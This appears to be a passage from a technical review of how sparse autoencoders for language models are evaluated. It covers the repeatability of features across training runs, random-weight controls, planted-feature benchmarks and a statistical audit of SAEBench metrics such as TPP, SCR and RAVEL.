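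The other view is that researchers should expect instability when several dictionaries describe the same activations equally well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that models represent many concepts as curved shapes instead of single directions. Days of the week, for example, form a loop. An SAE can represent the loop with a few features that together span the space containing it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. The stretches can begin and end in different places, so two training runs may divide the loop differently without either being wrong.

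When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The remaining instability could mean that several dictionaries are valid, or that the training objective leaves different runs stuck in different imperfect solutions. Both explanations could be true of different features. The difference matters in practice because if several dictionaries are valid, forcing every run to produce the same one would only repeat an arbitrary choice. Researchers would then do better to interpret groups of related features than single ones.

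### Adding repeatability to a suite

The existing SAEBench scores can't replace a test of repeatability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, scores for loss recovered and sparse probing were close to the reference. But in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. These figures may be too high, because the SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, both features have the same number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

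A method can look more repeatable than it is when its training runs share a starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that archetypal SAEs, which build their decoder directions from combinations of data points to make them more stable, seemed stable largely because every run started with the same decoder. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one seed for all the Gemma Scope SAEs, so that collection can't be used to measure how repeatable its features are.

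A suite would therefore need at least a few SAEs for each configuration it tests, each trained from independent starting weights. Three runs per configuration would turn SAEBench's collection of more than 200 SAEs into more than 600, so it might test only a selection. A few runs are enough to estimate the average stability of a dictionary's features, but not to classify individual features as stable or unstable. If an SAE is compared with four others, a feature that recurs in 80% of runs has a 41% chance of appearing in all four and looking perfectly stable.

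The suite would also need to report:

- what the runs have in common, including starting weights, training data and data order, since Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed;
- the matching rule, with results at several thresholds, because one number can hide large differences. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the average best-match similarity, the share of features above 0.7 and the share that pass the strict rule;
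- results by firing frequency, with dead features counted separately;
- reconstruction and L0, since a design can gain stability by reconstructing less;
- how well the subspaces match, and whether ablating matched features has the same effect;
- a baseline from SAEs trained on a model with random weights. In Gerasimov and colleagues' version of this test, many features still had good descriptions, but few of them recurred.

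## Whether the metrics measure feature quality

The tests described so far are useful only if better features get higher scores. In 2026, researchers tested this indirectly. They scored SAEs that they had deliberately kept from learning properly, trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and reran the SAEBench tests to see whether the results were consistent.

### SAEs with random parts

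If a metric measures what an SAE has learned, an SAE that can't learn much should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues built three such controls by fixing part of the SAE at random values and training the rest as usual:

- *Frozen decoder*: the decoder directions stay random, so the SAE can learn only when each feature fires and how strongly.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only each feature's threshold and decoder direction.
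- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 features and an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
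|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

*Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averages over three runs, from Korznikov and colleagues.*

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL, came close to it in explained variance, and had almost the same description score (0.88 against 0.90, in a version of the test where guessing scores 0.5). The frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained SAE on one-feature probing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs on the standard metrics, but no single control matched them on every metric. The frozen decoder explained much less of the variance, the soft-frozen decoder was clearly worse at probing, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's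 features had description scores above 0.7.

Some of the apparent ties are also uninformative. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on RAVEL and the controls scored 0.49 to 0.51, but an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so none of these SAEs did anything useful on this test. Across all layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equal.

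### What random controls prove

The controls do well partly because they can still learn a lot. A frozen decoder doesn't stop the encoder from learning when to fire, and probing and description scores depend only on when and how strongly features fire. Chanin demonstrated this with a simpler control. He shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, so each feature fired on the same texts as before but added another feature's direction. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same L0.

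| SAE | Probing, k = 5 | Descriptions | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

*From Chanin, using fewer datasets and features than the full suite. SCR and TPP ablate ten features.*

Shuffling had no effect on probing or description scores, so a high score on either is no evidence about the decoder. The fully random SAE did worse than the trained one on every test, including sae-probes. Its description score was about what a judge gets by always answering "no" (0.71). But its probing accuracy was 0.744, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because a wide random dictionary contains some features that correlate with French or sports news by chance. Someone without this baseline could easily mistake that accuracy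 for a sign of learning.

The soft-frozen decoder is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions starting within the permitted distance of a particular concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the control can't represent the model's concepts. However, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can move to

0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × concept direction

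A direction in the soft-frozen decoder can have length 1 and the required similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn a noisy version of many concepts, and the encoder can learn without restriction.

The control does show that the noise barely affects some metrics. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while RAVEL fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-feature probing from 0.659 to 0.637. An SAE can therefore get a good RAVEL score with decoder directions that are mostly random. This undermines RAVEL as proof that the directions are right, but it doesn't show that the directions of trained SAEs are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues describe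 their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs.

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found interpretable features in models that had never been trained. These features can't represent anything the model learned, but they can represent the text, because even a model with random weights passes on information about the input token. An SAE trained on such a model could find a perfectly explainable feature for the word "Paris".

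Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison using SAEBench and found that SAEs on the trained model did clearly better on sparse probing and SCR. Coverage in the chess experiments was also far higher on the trained model than on the untrained one. Random models therefore seem to be a problem mainly for description scores, which can be as high for a feature that represents a single word as for one that represents an abstract idea. A test that requires concepts beyond the current token is harder to pass without a trained model.

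### Planted features

Artificial data allow a more direct check, but the results can depend heavily on details such as how often each feature occurs. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 features to match. When all the planted features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered only 43%, still far more than the other designs. On real activations, however, the random controls were as competitive with TopK as with the other designs.

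In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make the data more realistic and standardise them so that researchers could compare results. Their standard dataset has 16,384 ground-truth features in 768 dimensions. The average similarity between a feature's direction and the closest other feature's direction is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

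Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has one general feature at the top, 4 below it, then 16, then 64. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and only one child of the same parent can be active at once. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Some features tend to occur together, and firing rates range from common to very rare, with about 34 features active at a time. Each activation is then

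x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of ground-truth feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it is absent), and b is a constant. The SAE sees only x.

Two scores, which Chanin's later audit calls GT-MCC and GT-F1, compare the SAE with the planted (ground-truth) features. GT-MCC is Song and colleagues' PW-MCC with the planted features in place of a second SAE. It matches SAE features with planted ones and averages the absolute cosine similarity between the directions in each pair. GT-F1 measures how well each SAE feature's firing predicts that of its closest planted feature, and averages the F1 scores over all SAE features.

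GT-MCC and F1 can disagree. Suppose a ground-truth feature is present in 100 activations, and an SAE feature with a similarity of 0.95 to it fires in those 100 and in 200 others. The pair contributes 0.95 to GT-MCC, but the SAE feature has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is only 0.5. Neither score measures coverage. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, so at least 12,288 ground-truth features have no partner, and they don't lower either score.

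Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, despite poor reconstruction. Their GT-F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained directly on the artificial activations reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not recover.

*Matching Pursuit* SAEs choose one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations best but matched the planted features poorly. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, forcing the planted directions to overlap more, reconstruction got worse for the other designs but improved for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though their features got worse. These SAEs seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error without finding the features that produced the data.

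The ranking of designs depends on how researchers train them. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with their own training settings and scored them by the average best similarity between true and learned directions. At k = 20, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they ranked the other three in nearly the reverse order. The two teams also used different scores, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from training. The planted hierarchy may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed with general and specific concepts in mind.

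Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Its artificial activations are sums of a few fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. But a design that succeeds could still fail on real activations, which may contain curved concepts or other structure that the benchmark leaves out. The narrow dictionary also explains part of the failure, because 4,096 features can't represent 16,384 without omitting or mixing some. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this mismatch realistic, since an SAE for a language model probably always has fewer features than there are concepts to recover.

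### The right direction but no effect

A feature can have exactly the right decoder direction and still never fire when its concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a tiny network that compresses 32 ground-truth features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the network's activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13, then matched each of the 22 features to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign. A ground-truth feature counted as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.90.

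To test a match, Bal gave the network inputs containing only one ground-truth feature, ablated the matched SAE feature, and measured the effect on the output. If the SAE feature never fires on these inputs, ablating it doesn't change the output.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matches that never fired | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: recovered features | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
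| Second run: recovered features that never fired | 2 | 3 |

*From Bal. The first row counts all matches, whether or not they reached 0.90.*

The paper's abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features had no effect. This figure is 17 out of all 22 matches in the first run, and most of those probably had similarities below 0.90. The second run's figures, 3 of 18 and 2 of 22, are more meaningful. They are still notable because the two failures in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999.

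The good SAE's failures occurred because the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has (−1, 0). If the matching ignores sign, a single SAE feature with the direction (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 with both. But SAE features can't take negative values, so this one fires on A and never on B. Better training wouldn't fix this, because the SAE has found the line correctly.

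Subtracting the feature's direction from the activations strengthened B's output and had little effect on other outputs. The same feature was useless for detecting B but effective for steering the model towards it. Developers therefore need separate tests for monitoring a concept and for controlling it.

GT-MCC ignores sign too, but the planted directions in SynthSAEBench are nearly at right angles, so opposite pairs should be rare there. It is unclear how common they are in real models. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using average activations in place of true directions and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched features never fired. A single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This might be a fault in the dictionary, but it could also come from estimating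 each direction from eight positive and eight negative prompts.

### How much scores vary between runs

In May 2026, Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, published the most thorough check of the suite. He tested sparse probing, sae-probes, description scores, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models.

He first ran each test five times on one trained Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, changing only the evaluation seed. Any variation in the scores therefore comes from the test and not the SAE.

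| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
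| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

*From Chanin.*

The last column is for someone who runs a test once on each of two SAEs and wants to know whether the difference is more than noise. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the 95% threshold uses a factor of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

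smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one feature, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035. The Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features scored 0.756 on this test, 0.034 higher than the wider SAE. With only one run of each, that gap would have been slightly too small to trust. Chanin averaged five runs of each, which by the same reasoning lowers the threshold to about 0.013, so the difference is probably real.

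TPP is the noisiest test when the number of features is small enough for people to inspect. With 20 ablated features, the number on which Karvonen and colleagues focus, it scored 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The smallest reliable difference is then 0.063, which is larger than the score itself. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average, which is the final score, varied by only 0.001. Runs that changed the target attribute more often must therefore also have disturbed the other attributes more.

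Chanin found broadly similar patterns in three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 Small and one for Llama 3.1 8B. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench so that the same settings, including the random seed, always give the same score, but the score still varies from one seed to another.

### Comparing the scores with planted truth

A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of L0, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. For sparse probing, a task might be to tell whether ground-truth feature 1,347 is present. Other tasks used combinations such as "feature 12 or feature 123", because a human concept may correspond to several features. For example, "the letter L" covers both capital and lowercase.

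He then calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and each of the two measures of true quality. A good test should have a clearly positive correlation with at least one of them.

| Test | Features used | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
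| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

*From Chanin, for concepts that the SAEs had room to learn.*

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 features, almost every SAE identified individual ground-truth features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

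TPP with ten features was unrelated to GT-MCC and tended to be higher in SAEs with a lower GT-F1. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on rarer ground-truth features, which he assumed SAEs of this width would not learn. TPP's correlation with GT-MCC should have been near zero for these features, but it was 0.42, higher than for the features the SAEs were wide enough to learn.

SCR correlated positively with quality when Chanin ablated few features and negatively when he ablated many. He also built a perfect dictionary from the first 4,096 ground-truth directions, with exactly the right activations. With ten features ablated, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

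A likely reason is that the number of ablated features is fixed. In these tasks, the unwanted concept consists of one or two ground-truth features. A perfect dictionary represents it with only one or two features, so at least eight of the ten ablated features must represent something else, and removing them can harm the classifier. A worse dictionary may spread the concept over all ten. If this is right, SCR partly measures whether the number of ablated features suits the dictionary. That would also explain why the correlation turns negative when many features are ablated.

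Chanin repeated the analysis on three variants of the data with different firing rates or more variable strengths. Among trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the variants. These results are weaker evidence than those from the 35 SAEs, because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation of 0.90 among five is not statistically significant.

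### Scores during training

Finally, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations and tracked their scores at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, description scores and RAVEL's final score all improved. TPP improved when he ablated up to 10 features, but when he ablated 50 or more, TPP and SCR both got worse in all four SAEs. SCR with 10 features also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, in one of them by about 0.065 per billion tokens, roughly twice the smallest reliable difference.

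A score that falls during training doesn't necessarily mean the metric is wrong, although Chanin treats it that way. Because training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, more of it could make concepts harder to separate. Training encourages absorption, for example. But this can't explain why SCR with 500 features also correlated negatively with planted truth, so the metric is probably at fault at that setting. No TPP setting passed both checks. With ten features, scores rose during training but had no relation to GT-MCC, and with 500 the result was the opposite. SCR with ten features is less clearly flawed, because it followed planted truth fairly well, although its score fell during training in two of the four SAEs.

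Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant from three seeds, for 300 million tokens. He then split the variation in every score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

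| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, final score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Description score | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 features | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 features | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

*Sources of variation in scores, from Chanin.*

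In simulations of pure noise, the share for the variant exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of 34 metrics passed that threshold: sae-probes with one and with five features, RAVEL's final score, and four metrics that Chanin groups under reconstruction. Three of those four measure nearly the same thing, and the fourth is the share of features that are not dead.

Even these metrics didn't agree on the best variant. The variant with one nested dictionary per step always scored best on the reconstruction metrics, while the variant with two always scored best on sae-probes with five features. With one feature, the best variant on sae-probes depended on the training seed. The average rank correlation between pairs of informative metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Nobody knows whether the variants' features differ in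 quality, so the metrics may sometimes be correct in not separating them.

Training seeds account for a large share of the variation, but the earlier thresholds cover only the noise from rerunning a test on one trained SAE. Someone comparing two designs by training one SAE of each also has to allow for differences between training runs, which were the largest source of variation for sparse probing with one feature.

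### Which SAEBench results still hold

The audit also has gaps. The training experiments used one language model, with one seed for the four long runs and three for the Matryoshka variants. The comparison with planted features relies mainly on one artificial dataset. Description scores need real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test either against planted features. He tested a similar form of probing against them, but not sae-probes itself.

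Subject to these limits, the evidence casts most doubt on TPP results. Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that TPP scores were higher for SAEs with an L0 above 400. In Chanin's artificial data, TPP tended to rise as GT-F1 fell, and in most designs GT-F1 falls as L0 rises. The higher scores of dense SAEs may therefore come from the metric rather than from better separation of concepts.

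The main SCR results are more reliable than Chanin's advice to avoid the metric implies, because they ablate 20 features, and at that number SCR still correlated positively with GT-MCC. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the drop in SCR in wider dictionaries to feature splitting, but it could also occur because ablating 20 features suits some widths better than others. Small differences between designs in one-feature probing or description scores are unreliable unless they come from many SAEs.

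The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker but still holds. They led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Setting aside SCR and TPP leaves three, and the designs differed only slightly on sparse probing. RAVEL is consistent from run to run, but the soft-frozen decoder matched Matryoshka SAEs on it. Absorption is therefore the strongest evidence. Chanin did not audit it, but the designs differed widely on it, and there is a proof of why sparsity causes absorption. On planted features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first, but Korznikov and colleagues ranked it last.

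The suite's most general conclusion, that better reconstruction doesn't ensure better features, is the best supported. On both sets of artificial data, some SAEs reconstructed the activations well but matched the planted features poorly. Reconstruction metrics are the most stable in the suite, which makes them tempting to optimise, but their stability isn't evidence that they measure feature quality.
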